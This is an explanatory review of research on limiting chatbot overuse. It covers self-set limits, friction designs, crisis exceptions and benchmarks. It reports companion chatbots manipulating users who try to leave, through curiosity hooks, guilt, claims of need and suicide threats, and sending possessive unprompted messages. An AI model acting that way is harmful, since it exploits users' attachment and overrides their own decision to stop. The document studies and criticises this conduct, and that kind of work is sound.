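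Using an app less didn't make people noticeably happier. People with limits less often reported using their phones for longer than they intended, but their overall well-being rose by only 0.04 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well-being outcomes* (Brockmeier, Mertens and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from the trial of Wellspent, the reminder app with self-set daily budgets. Changes in well-being did not differ significantly between the groups, although stress fell more among people who considered their phone use a bigger problem. The trial had 70 participants, of whom 52 completed the follow-up, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

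### Plans without enforcement

People can also make a plan and rely on themselves to keep it. Brockmeier, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *Planning a digital detox*, tested this with 787 students in Germany who were preparing for exams. The researchers randomly assigned 389 of them to write three plans for putting their phones away while studying. Each plan tied a particular study session to an action, such as switching the phone off before revising biology on Thursday afternoon. These students also wrote three plans for handling obstacles, and the researchers advised them to use a photo of the plans as their phone's background. The control group answered questions about their diet.

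An app then logged phone use for three weeks, providing usable data from 555 students. The planning group didn't differ significantly from the control group in total phone time or time on social media. The planners did become slightly more confident that they could put their phones away, and greater confidence was associated with less use the following week. But this indirect effect was only about three and a half minutes a day, out of more than four hours of daily phone use.

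One explanation, based on the beta-delta model, is that a written plan barely makes it harder to pick up the phone, so the decision at the moment of temptation stays much the same. The trial can't confirm this, because the plans covered study sessions while the app measured the whole day. Students may have followed their plans in the library and then made up for it by using their phones more in the evening. They also wrote the plans only once and had no formal chance to revise them when their timetables changed.

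### Pauses and gradual friction

Friction is added delay or effort meant to interrupt automatic use. Each time someone tries to open a chosen app, for example, the app one sec shows a message, makes them wait briefly and lets them cancel. *Restoring Engagement in Digital Self-Control Tools Using Nudge Reconfiguration Prompts*, by Peña-Albert, Ingram and colleagues, reports that Grüning and colleagues found one sec effective over six weeks, but adds that this much friction also provokes resistance. The paper also cites a meta-analysis that linked control tools to lower smartphone use but didn't address whether disconnecting makes people feel better.

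A pause each time someone opens a chatbot also reaches people who use it often but briefly, whom a timer for long sessions would miss. Among young Americans, self-described dependence was associated with how often they used chatbots, not how long their sessions lasted, so the pause may be more useful than the timer.

Friction can also build up during use. *Can't Stop* (Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues, 2026) compared two gradual versions with an ordinary pop-up in a seven-day study of 104 adults in the United States and Britain. After 15 minutes of continuous scrolling through short videos, participants' phones randomly displayed a dismissible message suggesting a break, slowly covered the video with black spots, or vibrated more and more strongly. The spots and vibrations took three and a half minutes to reach full strength.

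The pop-up stopped people fastest, within seven seconds half the time, compared with 28 seconds for the vibrations and 56 for the spots. People with low self-control, in particular, stopped sooner with the pop-up than with the vibrations. But people who took more than about a minute to stop rated the pop-up noticeably lower than those who stopped sooner. Ratings of the spots stayed steady for more than two and a half minutes.

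This is evidence for a clear interruption over a subtle one, but not for locking people out, since none of the three methods did that. The payment scheme may have exaggerated how quickly people stopped. Participants earned £0.50 for each questionnaire, and a questionnaire appeared only after they had stopped scrolling. They could immediately recognise a pop-up as a chance to earn, whereas the first faint spots were easier to miss. For a chatbot, the closest equivalent to the spots would be replies that arrive more and more slowly. If the result carries over, users would stop sooner when the chatbot told them their time was up than when its replies slowed down.

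### Why people switch their limits off

Reactance is the resistance people feel when something restricts their freedom. Even a limit that users set themselves can provoke it because, as Meinhardt and colleagues point out, people who run into a lockout didn't choose it at that moment. Earlier studies they cite found that people often dismiss timers, disable reminders and abandon lockout apps because they feel too controlled. A workplace study they also cite found that blocking distractions helped people with low self-control concentrate but caused stress for people with high self-control.

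Detox, an iPhone app, lets users choose how many minutes of continuous scrolling to allow themselves, and briefly blocks access when they reach that limit. Using the app's records, Peña--Albert and colleagues found that 252 of its 472 daily users, or 53%, had turned the limit off or set it too high to take effect. These people still completed a daily check-in, which Detox required before they could use the apps they had asked it to monitor, and which let them set an optional goal for the day.

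In November 2024 the researchers randomly chose 138 of the 252 and prompted them once to try a new limit of ten minutes' scrolling followed by a one-minute block. Sixty-three of them (46%) accepted. Before the prompt, about 30% of those 63 reached their limit on a given day. In the week afterwards 59% did, but within about a month the share had fallen back to the control group's level.

The researchers measured how often the limit took effect, not how long people spent on their phones. A lower limit takes effect more often even if people scroll just as much, so the study shows that many lapsed users will try again when asked, but not that they then scroll less. Users' stated wishes also did little to predict who would accept the prompt. People who accepted had not reported more regret about scrolling, or different screen-time goals, than people who refused, but they had chosen shorter limits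 beforehand and were less likely to pick "Chill" as their goal for the day.

The contrast with the 4% who permanently opted out in the Phone Dashboard trial is striking, but the two groups differ in too many ways to show which design keeps people longer. Even a strict limit is easy to override if a user can remove it with three taps. Phone Dashboard addressed this problem directly by delaying changes until the next day.

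### What such limits could look like in a chatbot

Designers could adapt these tools to chatbots in several ways. The evidence from phones supports the general approach but doesn't show how well any version would work in conversation.

| Tool | What the user sets | How it might help | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily budget | Minutes or messages per day | It covers scattered short sessions | It runs out before an urgent task |
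| Quiet hours | Times when the chatbot won't reply | It protects sleep | The user's schedule changes |
| Cooling-off period | A wait before a higher limit takes effect | It keeps the decision away from the moment of temptation | The user feels trapped and deletes the app |
| Limit by purpose | Separate allowances for, say, role-play and work | It leaves useful tasks alone | The software misjudges the purpose |
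| Usage summary | Which figures to see, and how often | It corrects a mistaken idea of one's use | It doesn't constrain anything |
| Agreed plan | What the chatbot should say, and when | It can refer to the user's own reasons | The user talks the chatbot out of it |

A daily budget can count minutes or messages. Minutes suit a video feed, but they are a poorer measure of chatbot use, because a person can leave a chatbot open for an hour while cooking or send forty messages in ten minutes. Counting messages avoids this problem but may encourage people to write longer ones. A user who wants to protect their sleep can avoid both problems by setting quiet hours, which require only a clock.

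Limits by purpose matter most for general assistants. Someone who talks to ChatGPT about their loneliness at night may also need it for work the next morning, and a phone's app limit applies to both uses. The chatbot's maker could limit only one, but it would have to classify conversations that may be very private. It would also make mistakes, since a chat about a cover letter can turn into one about a miserable job. And a user who has used up their role-play time could describe the next scene as help with a short story.

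Usage summaries are easier to build. *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (Jeon, Bunyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-day design workshop with 13 Americans aged 18 to 24. One team sketched a "ChatGPT Wrapped", modelled on Spotify's yearly listening summary, that would show people how they used AI for mental health support and give them small weekly tasks, such as having dinner with a friend. The workshop did not produce a working tool. There is also some reason to be cautious about relying on summaries alone, because the control group in the Phone Dashboard trial could see their screen time whenever they liked and still underestimated how much they would use their phones.

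The most distinctive option is to ask the chatbot itself to enforce a plan. A user could write at noon, "If I'm still here at eleven, tell me to go to bed, and don't let me talk you out of it." A chatbot with memory and access to a clock could repeat the user's own reasons back to them, which a pop-up usually can't do. But the user may be able to override the request with one sentence. When Jeon and colleagues asked participants what they would do if a chatbot pushed back, several described rewording the request or starting a new conversation. Arguing about bedtime could also keep the user chatting for another twenty minutes. The chatbot could deliver the message well, but ordinary software outside the conversation would have to enforce the limit.

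### Controls for adults and controls for parents

Adults can already limit their use of a chatbot app with the tools built into their phones, Apple's Screen Time and Google's Digital Wellbeing. But Allcott and colleagues note that people can override most such limits immediately. In the midnight example, the inconvenience of tapping through a warning would probably be less than 1. A limit on the phone app also doesn't restrict use of the same chatbot on a work computer.

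Parents can limit a teenager's chatbot use more firmly than adults can limit their own. In September 2025, OpenAI launched parental controls for ChatGPT that let a parent set quiet hours when a teenager can't use their linked account. Nothing technical prevents OpenAI from giving adults the same setting for their own accounts, with any change delayed until the following day. For now, an adult can create a rough equivalent by asking a friend to choose their Screen Time passcode.

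Parental controls differ somewhat from self-set limits because the teenager may never have wanted a limit. Allcott and colleagues suggest that parental controls can replace a commitment device when children can't yet regulate their own use. They argue that adolescents may not have settled views about how much use is good for them, and so may have little interest in committing to a limit. This is a reasonable guess that their trial did not test, since it included nobody under 18. The argument is weaker for a 17-year-old who wants to sleep before an exam and would gladly set the quiet hours herself.

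### Six kinds of friction in a writing task

Researchers have tested friction inside chatbot conversations, but for a different purpose. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (August 2026), Chen and Gero built six interfaces that made each exchange harder in some way. Each of 24 participants wrote paragraphs of 50 to 80 words with each of the six interfaces, with an ordinary ChatGPT interface, and without any AI.

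With ordinary ChatGPT, people took an average of 3.15 minutes and rated their sense of ownership of the text at 2 out of 5. The table compares each friction with these results.

| Friction | How it worked | Workload | Time | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think Multiplier | Prompts needed at least 20 words, and replies were about half as long as the prompt | Higher, with the largest rise in frustration | +3.41 minutes | +1.92 |
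| User Echo | Users drafted their own answer before the chatbot replied | Higher, with the smallest rise in frustration | Smaller increase | +1.04 |
| Hold Reveal | Users held down four keys to see the reply | Higher, especially physically | Smaller increase | +1.00 |
| Timer Lockout | The reply disappeared again after 15 seconds | Higher, especially physically, and very frustrating | Smaller increase | +1.21 |
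| Less is More | Each reply was one sentence long | Higher | Smaller increase | +1.38 |
| Elenchus | The chatbot replied only with questions | Higher | +2.96 minutes | +2.25 |

All six frictions therefore gave people a stronger sense that the writing was theirs, but they also required more work and time. Writing without the chatbot increased ownership even more, by 2.71 points, and was faster on average than writing with any of the frictions.

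The frictions differed more in how they affected what people remembered. After an interview and some arithmetic, people could reproduce 38% of what they had written with ordinary ChatGPT and 88% of what they had written alone, by the researchers' scoring. Elenchus raised the ChatGPT score by 40 percentage points. User Echo was the only friction that didn't significantly improve recall, perhaps because people still received complete paragraphs once they supplied an idea of their own.

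People also found ways around the rules. To reach the minimum length in Think Multiplier, one participant padded prompts with strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies. Time limits have the same weakness. A rule based on something easy to fake, such as word count, adds a chore but may not make people think more.

Chen and Gero were trying to reduce unthinking reliance on a chatbot's answers, and they say that discouraging use was not their aim. They discarded a design that hid replies behind a long delay, which they thought might suit people who want to leave a distracting app but seemed punitive in a short exchange. People can rely on a chatbot more while spending less time with it, as when a student has ChatGPT write a whole essay in three minutes. People using Less is More sent about six prompts per paragraph, compared with two for ordinary ChatGPT,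 so one-sentence replies could well make sessions longer.

The study is more relevant to the young adults who called themselves dependent because they handed over their homework and decisions. A daily budget would do little for them if each request takes only a minute. They might prefer friction they can switch on for studying and off for everything else, like ChatGPT's Study Mode, which works through problems step by step instead of simply giving an answer. Several of Chen and Gero's participants wanted this kind of choice. But people could also switch the friction off just when they are tempted to, so a person with strong present bias would still need a limit on changing the setting.

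### Switching to another chatbot

A limit on one chatbot works only if the person wouldn't switch to another. Suppose the person in the midnight example has locked their usual chatbot but can open a free one, and an hour with it would also leave them worse off by 15 tomorrow. Tonight they count that loss as only 9 (0.6 × 15), so they will switch if the hour is worth more than 9 to them. If it is worth 9.5, the limit fails, but if it is worth only 8 because the new chatbot knows nothing about them, they go to bed.

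For many tasks, users can easily switch from one general assistant to another, so they are likely to get around a limit on just one. A companion that has the user's history and a familiar character is harder to replace, so a limit on it may work better. Someone who wants to stop chatting altogether at eleven would do better with a limit that covers every chatbot on their devices. A phone's operating system is better placed to provide that than any one chatbot company.

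The phone evidence suggests that switching doesn't completely cancel the benefit. The 22-minute reduction in the Phone Dashboard trial was for six apps together, so it accounts for people who reached their limit on Instagram and moved to YouTube. But Allcott and colleagues recorded only phone use. Some of the saved time may have gone to a laptop or a television, and a chatbot user who moves to a laptop may resume the same conversation.

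### Being locked out in a crisis

Someone who sets quiet hours during the day is usually thinking of an ordinary night. The limit could also take effect on a night when they are frightened or thinking about suicide and have nobody else to talk to. Obstacles to overriding the limit that make sense for idle chat should not keep them from using the chatbot then.

Participants in the workshop run by Jeon and colleagues disagreed about what a chatbot should do for people in serious need. One argued that it should provide some support to those who can't get conventional care, for example because they have no insurance or face abuse at home. Another thought it should direct people to human help as quickly as possible. A lock screen that only blocks access does neither. A better one would show how to reach a crisis line or emergency services and let the user send a message saying they need help now.

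Some people would use that exception to keep chatting. A company could reduce the temptation by limiting the emergency conversation to the crisis and leaving out the companion character. It shouldn't demand proof, because wrongly refusing a plea could lead to a death, which is far worse than the late night that a false claim would allow. Phone-level limits can't distinguish a crisis from ordinary chat because they have no information about what the user wants to say. Screen Time is relatively safe in a crisis because users can override it immediately, though this also makes it a weak commitment device.

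## The case for changing how the chatbot behaves when people want to leave

A person who heeds a reminder to stop at eleven o'clock still has to end the conversation, and the chatbot will reply to whatever they type before leaving. The reminder has worked if the chatbot just says "good night", but if it promises to tell them a secret, they have a new reason to stay and must decide again whether to leave. A reminder appears only once or twice in an evening, while the chatbot replies to every message, so reminders can do little against replies that discourage leaving.

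Supporters therefore want companies to start by changing how the chatbot responds when people try to leave. Someone who types "I'm off to bed" has already decided how much use is enough. Unlike a limit, this change doesn't inconvenience people who are happy with their use, because someone who wants another hour of role-play doesn't say goodbye. It also helps naive users, who never set a limit.

A manipulative farewell is a chatbot's reply to a user who says they are leaving, meant to keep them in the conversation through guilt, curiosity or pressure. De Freitas and colleagues studied how often companion apps send such replies and how people react to them.

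### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

Many people leave a chatbot without saying goodbye. Besides the Cleverbot and Flourish logs, the researchers searched 2,198 conversations from an earlier study in which 314 people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day. They found a goodbye in 11.8% of these conversations, close to the share for Flourish. Better replies to goodbyes would therefore affect only a minority of conversations, though a larger share of the long ones.

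To audit six companion apps, the researchers had the AI model GPT-4o play the user. It exchanged four messages with each app's chatbot and then sent a goodbye from a prepared list. Two people classified 200 replies from each app. The manipulative share was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five. Flourish, the wellness app, sent no manipulative replies.

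Nobody in the audit was really leaving, although the paper's abstract calls these "real farewells". The audit shows how the apps treated a new user after four exchanges, and they may treat someone who has used them for two years differently. The researchers had finished it by late May 2025, so the apps may have changed since. Still, Flourish shows that a company can sell a companion that doesn't try to stop people from leaving, though one app isn't enough to tell whether its wellness mission is the reason.

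### How long each reply kept people

The researchers then tested five of the six tactics on 1,161 adults. Each participant chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4, and then had to say goodbye. Jessie answered with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies, chosen at random. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

The table combines the results with the audit and a later experiment in which people rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that replied this way.

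| Reply | What it does | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Time spent after goodbye | Messages sent after goodbye | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Says goodbye | n/a | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Curiosity hook | Hints at something more to come | 15.5% | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint | Describes holding the user back | 13.4% | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
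| Pressure to respond | Demands an answer | 19.8% | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| Premature exit | Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | Claims to need the user | 21.1% | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had said nothing | 3.2% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The audit shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

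All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The curiosity hook ("Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing") worked best. People who received it sent nearly 16 times as many messages as those who got the neutral reply. The multiple is large partly because hardly anyone wrote back to a neutral goodbye. In absolute terms, the hook added 82 seconds.

Someone who said goodbye four times a day and got a manipulative farewell every time would lose about five and a half minutes a day if the farewells never stopped working, much less than the 29 minutes a day that Wellspent's reminders saved. The ten-minute cap may have hidden some longer relapses, but the best objection to manipulative farewells is probably that they take time from someone who has just said they want to stop, rather than how much time they take.

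The experiment also differed from ordinary use in ways that could have affected the result. Participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so they may not have particularly wanted to leave. They had known Jessie for 15 minutes. They were also paid $3 to take part, and some may have felt they should hear the chatbot out. The researchers paid a bonus for extra minutes but didn't announce it beforehand, so it can't explain why people stayed.

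### Curiosity, anger and politeness

Afterwards, participants rated how they had felt when they read Jessie's reply. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the hook. Anger helped explain why all five manipulative replies drew more messages and words, but not why people stayed longer, which suggests that angry participants wrote back briefly to object. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the effects. The researchers randomised the replies but not the feelings, so the experiment provides weaker evidence about why people stayed than about how long they stayed.

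A second experiment, with 1,160 people, supports the curiosity explanation. After a 15-minute chat, people who received the hook rated their curiosity at 68 out of 100, compared with 52 for those who received a neutral reply. The two groups' ratings of how enjoyable it would be to continue were almost the same, at 57 and 58. The hook therefore made people want to hear more without making them expect to enjoy it more, which resembles the separation between wanting and liking.

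The same experiment compared 5-minute chats with 15-minute chats, and the hook worked equally well after both. A company that dropped manipulative farewells only for its long-term users would therefore leave newcomers exposed to them. The experiment can't show what happens after months of conversation, when guilt might matter more.

Politeness also played a part. The researchers read 250 conversations from the first experiment in which the person answered a manipulative reply. In 75% of them the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they responded politely. One participant kept reassuring Jessie after it said it feared being left alone again. Another, whom Jessie had "grabbed" by the arm, offered to come back after eight that evening. People can evidently feel bound by manners even with a chatbot they met 15 minutes ago, though this sample excludes everyone who left without answering.

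### Why customers may not punish the most effective tactic

Companies might drop manipulative farewells on their own if customers disliked them enough to quit. In their last experiment, De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people a short exchange from an invented app and asked what they would do. Farewells that used restraint or emotional neglect made people much more inclined to quit and to criticise the app to others. The curiosity hook had neither effect, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye.

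The most effective tactic was therefore also the one customers were least likely to punish. A company that judged its chatbot's replies by time spent and complaints received would drop the clingy replies and keep the "one more thing" hook. California's SB 243, as enacted, wouldn't prevent this. However, these participants judged a single exchange they hadn't taken part in, and they might feel differently if a chatbot used the hook on them ten times in a week.

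### Relationship-based deceptive patterns

A chatbot can discourage someone from leaving long before they say goodbye. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with chatbots when they were between 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats. Six of the 16 had relationships with a general assistant, such as ChatGPT or Grok.

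Chen and Hiniker define relationship-based deceptive patterns as features that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, to get them to serve the product's interests instead of their own. Such patterns are older than chatbots. Some websites, for example, word the button for declining an offer so that clicking it feels like letting someone down.

A companion chatbot can apply the same pressure over weeks. One woman's AI boyfriend blocked her when they argued, and she used up her free daily messages trying to win him back, then had to pay for more. Another woman decided to delete Replika once her exams were over, but the farewell conversation made her doubt her decision. A Character.AI character threatened to kill itself when a woman tried to end the relationship, and she said this left her scared to try another one.

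Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design companions to keep users, but their interviews can't establish intent. A user created the character that threatened suicide and based it on a mentally ill character from a book, so the threat may have come from the character's description. De Freitas and colleagues also leave open whether manipulative farewells come from a developer's instructions or from the model's training. The user feels the same pressure either way, but the remedy differs. A company can delete an instruction in minutes, but it may have to retrain a model that learned the behavior in training.

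The study also can't show how common such conduct is. Chen and Hiniker recruited through Reddit, Discord and RedNote, approached some people who had already written publicly about their relationships, and saw only the excerpts that participants chose. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) draws on logs from people who often used chatbots very heavily. In these logs, conversations went on more than twice as long after messages that expressed romantic interest as after other messages. This is a correlation, and people falling in love with a chatbot would presumably talk to it longer anyway.

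### Questions at the end of every answer

Chen and Hiniker's participants reported that their companions ended almost every reply with a question. One man told his companion that talking had made him feel better, which could have been a good place to stop, but the companion asked him to say more about how he felt now.

Researchers disagree about whether follow-up questions are a fault. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025), a set of 368 test messages for chatbots, counts them as a retention strategy when they prolong a conversation beyond what the user needed to know. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), which examines GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika in conversations with vulnerable people, treats a decline in follow-up questions as a shortcoming, arguing that questions help people work through a problem instead of brooding on it. A grading prompt in *EthicMind* (2026) gives higher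 marks to replies that encourage further dialogue, but it exempts replies to a farewell.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different conversations. A chatbot may need to ask someone describing a panic attack what happened, but it doesn't need to ask about dinner plans when someone wants to know how long to boil an egg. A reasonable test is whether the answer would change the help the chatbot gives next. Asking which airport someone is leaving from meets this test when they want a flight, but asking "What else is on your mind?" after answering the egg question does not.

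The test works less well for companion chatbots, because talking is the purpose of the conversation and almost any question could pass. Their designers could let more replies end with a statement. Chen and Hiniker point out that loving partners don't end every turn with a question.

None of these studies randomly removed the closing questions to see whether people stopped sooner. A chatbot company could easily run that experiment, and it would be more informative than further argument about what the questions are for.

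### Messages that call people back

Some companions send messages when the app is closed. When one of Chen and Hiniker's participants travelled to her boyfriend's city, her AI companion sent notifications asking where she was and why she was with someone else. Another woman suspected that her companion's unprompted messages were partly the platform's way of getting her to chat, but this didn't stop her from coming to feel that the companion might need her company more than she needed his.

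Notifications could matter more than manipulative farewells. If a notification leads to a ten-minute chat that the person wouldn't otherwise have had, it adds 600 seconds, about seven times as much as the curiosity hook. It also makes use more frequent, which a timer for long sessions doesn't prevent. But the ten minutes is an assumption, and researchers have mostly studied what chatbots do during conversations.

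Some unprompted messages are useful, such as a reminder to take medicine or encouragement on the morning of an exam, but the user should have asked for the message and chosen roughly when it arrives. A companion chatbot that writes "I miss you" because the user hasn't opened the app for days meets neither condition. Companies could turn such messages off by default and let people who enjoy them turn them on.

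### One goodbye, two replies

Suppose a woman is writing a pirate story with a companion chatbot, and at 11:20 p.m. she types that she is going to bed. Another half hour would bring her a benefit of 4 now and a harm of 10 tomorrow. If she has the same present bias as the person in the earlier midnight example (a beta of 0.6), she counts tomorrow's harm as 6. Staying is worth 4 − 6 = −2 to her, so she is right to think she can leave.

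The companion could reply with a hook: "Good night! Although the captain has just remembered who betrayed him. Do you want to know?" If her curiosity adds 3 to the pull of staying, staying now seems worth 7 − 6 = 1, so she stays. If the hook adds curiosity but no enjoyment, as the experiments suggest, the half hour still brings her a benefit of only 4 and a loss of 10, so the hook leaves her worse off by 6.

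Or it could reply with a clean ending: "Good night. I've saved the story at the point where the ship reaches the harbour." This gives her no new reason to stay, and she doesn't have to worry about losing her place. The story loses nothing, because the scene where the captain remembers his betrayer can wait until tomorrow.

A designer could write the rules for a clean ending like this:

- Accept the goodbye at once, in a sentence or two.
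- Don't ask a question or raise a new subject.
- Don't profess sadness or need, or remark on how early it is.
- Save anything unfinished and say where it stopped.
- Don't arrange the user's next visit unless they ask.
- If something can't wait, say it outright. A chatbot that has given the wrong dose of a medicine should correct it in the farewell, not offer to reveal "one more thing".
- If the user carries on writing, answer normally.

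The second and third rules exclude most of the tactics in the audit. The fourth follows a proposal by Namvarpour and colleagues that conversations have natural closing points and let users save their progress. They cite video game research in which players felt less frustrated when they could pause or save before leaving. The fifth would rule out telling a user to come back that night and report on his studying, as a chatbot did when one of Chen and Hiniker's participants left for school. Nobody has tested the whole list, but the neutral farewell in the Jessie experiment satisfied most of it, and people who received it typically left within seconds.

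The rules need an exception for a goodbye that may be a sign of suicide. In that case, the chatbot should ask directly whether the user is safe and help them reach a person. This prolongs the conversation, but it does so for the user's sake.

Role-play is a harder case, because some people want a character who begs them not to go. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a code of conduct for chatbots, with defaults that an informed adult can override, for instance by asking for role-play. A designer could apply this to goodbyes by keeping the pleading inside the story. The chatbot's character can plead with a lover who is leaving for war, but the chatbot should let the user go when she says her phone is about to die.

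The rules also don't cover people who wind down without saying goodbye. In *Beyond Small Talk*, Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) compared eight AI models with human supporters in a collection of emotional-support conversations. For several behaviours, the models differed from the humans most consistently when people stepped back from personal subjects. In one simulated conversation, for example, GPT-4.1 responded to a remark about a tight budget with practical encouragement, but after the user had confided something painful, it responded to a similar remark with consolation.

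Kwok and colleagues don't know whether users would find this attentive or unnecessary. But someone who has moved from a painful subject to a practical one may be getting ready to leave, and a reply that returns to the painful subject could draw them back in. A designer could have the chatbot become more matter-of-fact when the user does.

### When the chatbot itself suggests stopping

A chatbot could go further than letting people leave and suggest that they stop, which current models may seldom do unless instructed to. According to the news site ForkLog, HumaneBench, a 2025 test of whether AI models put users' well-being first, found that models encouraged people to keep chatting after hours of conversation instead of suggesting a break.

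Namvarpour and colleagues favour suggestions made within the conversation over blunt notifications, at least for teenagers. During a casual chat, a chatbot might mention the progress someone has made, or suggest seeing a friend. The researchers worry that rigid restrictions weaken young people's ability to manage themselves, and some of the teenagers whose posts they read had left Character.AI in frustration after it tightened its filters. But content filters are different from suggestions to take a break, and the posts don't show how teenagers would respond to the gentler approach.

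Weaving a suggestion to stop into the conversation also has drawbacks. In the trial of interruptions to short videos, people stopped sooner with a plain pop-up than with gradual cues. And a chatbot that steers someone towards bed without saying so is influencing them covertly, as a hook does, even if its aim is kinder. If a chatbot is going to suggest stopping, it should do so openly, for example by saying, "You said you wanted to be asleep by eleven, and it's ten past."

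That suggestion isn't paternalistic, because the user supplied the goal. A chatbot could also reasonably respond once if someone writes "I should have been in bed an hour ago". Without such a sign, it would have to guess whether a three-hour conversation at night belongs to a student who will regret it or a night-shift nurse on her day off. Many adults would be annoyed if a story-writing tool told them to go to bed.

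Companies therefore have good reason to stop chatbots from resisting when users try to leave before teaching them to suggest leaving. A company doesn't need a theory of what is good for users to let them leave, but it does need one to suggest that they stop, unless the user has provided one.

### What tests of AI models find

Researchers have built several benchmarks (standard sets of test conversations) to find out how models behave, which a company's stated aims, such as OpenAI's for ChatGPT, don't show.

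*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), one of the first such studies, reported "user retention" in 77% of the relevant test conversations, averaged over 14 models. The rate ranged from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. But the category records whether a chatbot tries to foster a friendship, especially by misrepresenting what it is, and does not cover how it responds to a goodbye. The researchers also wrote the prompts to provoke bad behaviour, and companies have long since replaced all 14 models.

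Newer tests suggest that some companies have improved. Huang and colleagues tested 26 models against nine rules. One rule forbids "engagement hooks", which they define as tactics that prolong a conversation, encourage return visits or foster dependency beyond what the user asked for. Grok-3 broke the nine rules in 67.3% of checks, the highest rate of any model. Grok-4.7, released 19 months later, had the lowest rate, at 13.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 broke them in 28.6% of checks, while the open-weight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba stayed at around 60%.

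These rates cover all nine rules, including those on flattery and on admitting to being an AI, so a model with a low overall rate could still use many hooks. They also don't show how often models break the rules in everyday use, because the researchers chose messages that had already led older models to break one.

Kwok and colleagues measured retention separately, using INTIMA's definition. All eight of their models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored higher than the human supporters. Part of the difference may simply be that human supporters get tired and have other things to do. Three of the eight models also served as the judges, so they were partly rating their own responses.

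Longer conversations are harder to score. In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) had an AI play users who became steadily more attached over up to 12 exchanges. One of their seven measures covers emotion that the chatbot introduces unprompted, including distress when a session ends. By the scores of their main judge, which was also an AI model, six of the eight models encouraged the simulated users' attachment significantly more than they did in ordinary conversations. But a second AI judge reached the opposite conclusion from the first in 10 of 24 comparisons.

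The ranking of the models was a more reliable result, and both judges agreed on it. Models from the same company tended to behave alike, but behavior differed considerably between companies. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that training choices matter more than a model's size. If so, a company whose chatbot discourages users from leaving can probably change that without making it less capable.

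None of these benchmarks focuses on goodbyes. They also mostly test models outside the products people use. In those products, a company's hidden instructions, a character's description and months of memory could all change the reply. A better test would repeat the six-app audit in current products, including general assistants, using both new accounts and accounts with months of history. After each goodbye, the researchers would leave the app closed for a week and count the messages it sent.

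## The case that heavy use is usually a choice, and how to tell when it is not

Reminders, self-set limits and clean goodbyes help people who want to use a chatbot less. People who would leave that choice to adults think most heavy users don't want to cut back. In their view, someone who talks to a chatbot for three hours usually finds it worth the time, and a designer who treats those hours as a symptom of a problem is putting their own preferences ahead of the user's.

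This is an argument against limits that a company or government imposes on everyone, not against limits that people set for themselves. It also doesn't justify a chatbot manipulating people into staying when they say goodbye, because they have already chosen to leave.

### What its defenders argue

The first argument is that people value these conversations. In an August 2025 post reproduced in *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that if people get good advice, make progress towards their own goals and grow more satisfied with their lives over the years, OpenAI will be proud of ChatGPT even if they rely on it a lot. Altman has a financial interest in saying so, but some users make the same point more strongly. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes one person who credited GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model, with helping them through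 anxiety and depression.

Some experiments support such accounts. De Freitas reviews research in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger, and better than watching YouTube or keeping a journal. The relief recurred each day for a week but didn't build up. In another study he cites, 3% of Replika users said the app had helped keep them from suicide. He concludes that attachment to a companion can be good for people, and that companies should stop exploiting it rather than try to prevent it. But he also cites a study in which texting a chatbot every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen person.

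Defenders also argue that the evidence doesn't justify talk of addiction. In *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) point out that new technologies have often set off moral panics. They argue that researchers should call a behaviour addictive only with convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, distress and trouble functioning in daily life, and that studies of chatbots hadn't provided such evidence. They warn that a premature label could lead to needless treatment and excessive regulation of useful tools.

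The position on diagnosis hasn't changed much since their paper appeared in early 2025. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, notes that neither of the two main diagnostic manuals recognises a disorder of chatbot use. He finds the line between high engagement and problematic use still unclear, and most of the research consists of surveys taken at a single point in time. But he thinks clinicians should watch for people who have lost control of their use or whose lives are suffering.

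The third argument is that protections aimed at a minority burden everyone. In October 2025, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about mental health, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many users who had no such problems (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT will become friendly again*, 2025). He was talking about what ChatGPT would say, but the same objection would apply to a compulsory daily limit.

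The argument about addiction is sound, but it doesn't show that heavy use is chosen, since much unwanted use falls far short of a disorder. In the Phone Dashboard trial, economists estimated that self-control problems accounted for 31% of the time people spent on six tempting phone apps. If chatbot use were similar, self-control problems would account for a good deal of it, though most would still be chosen.

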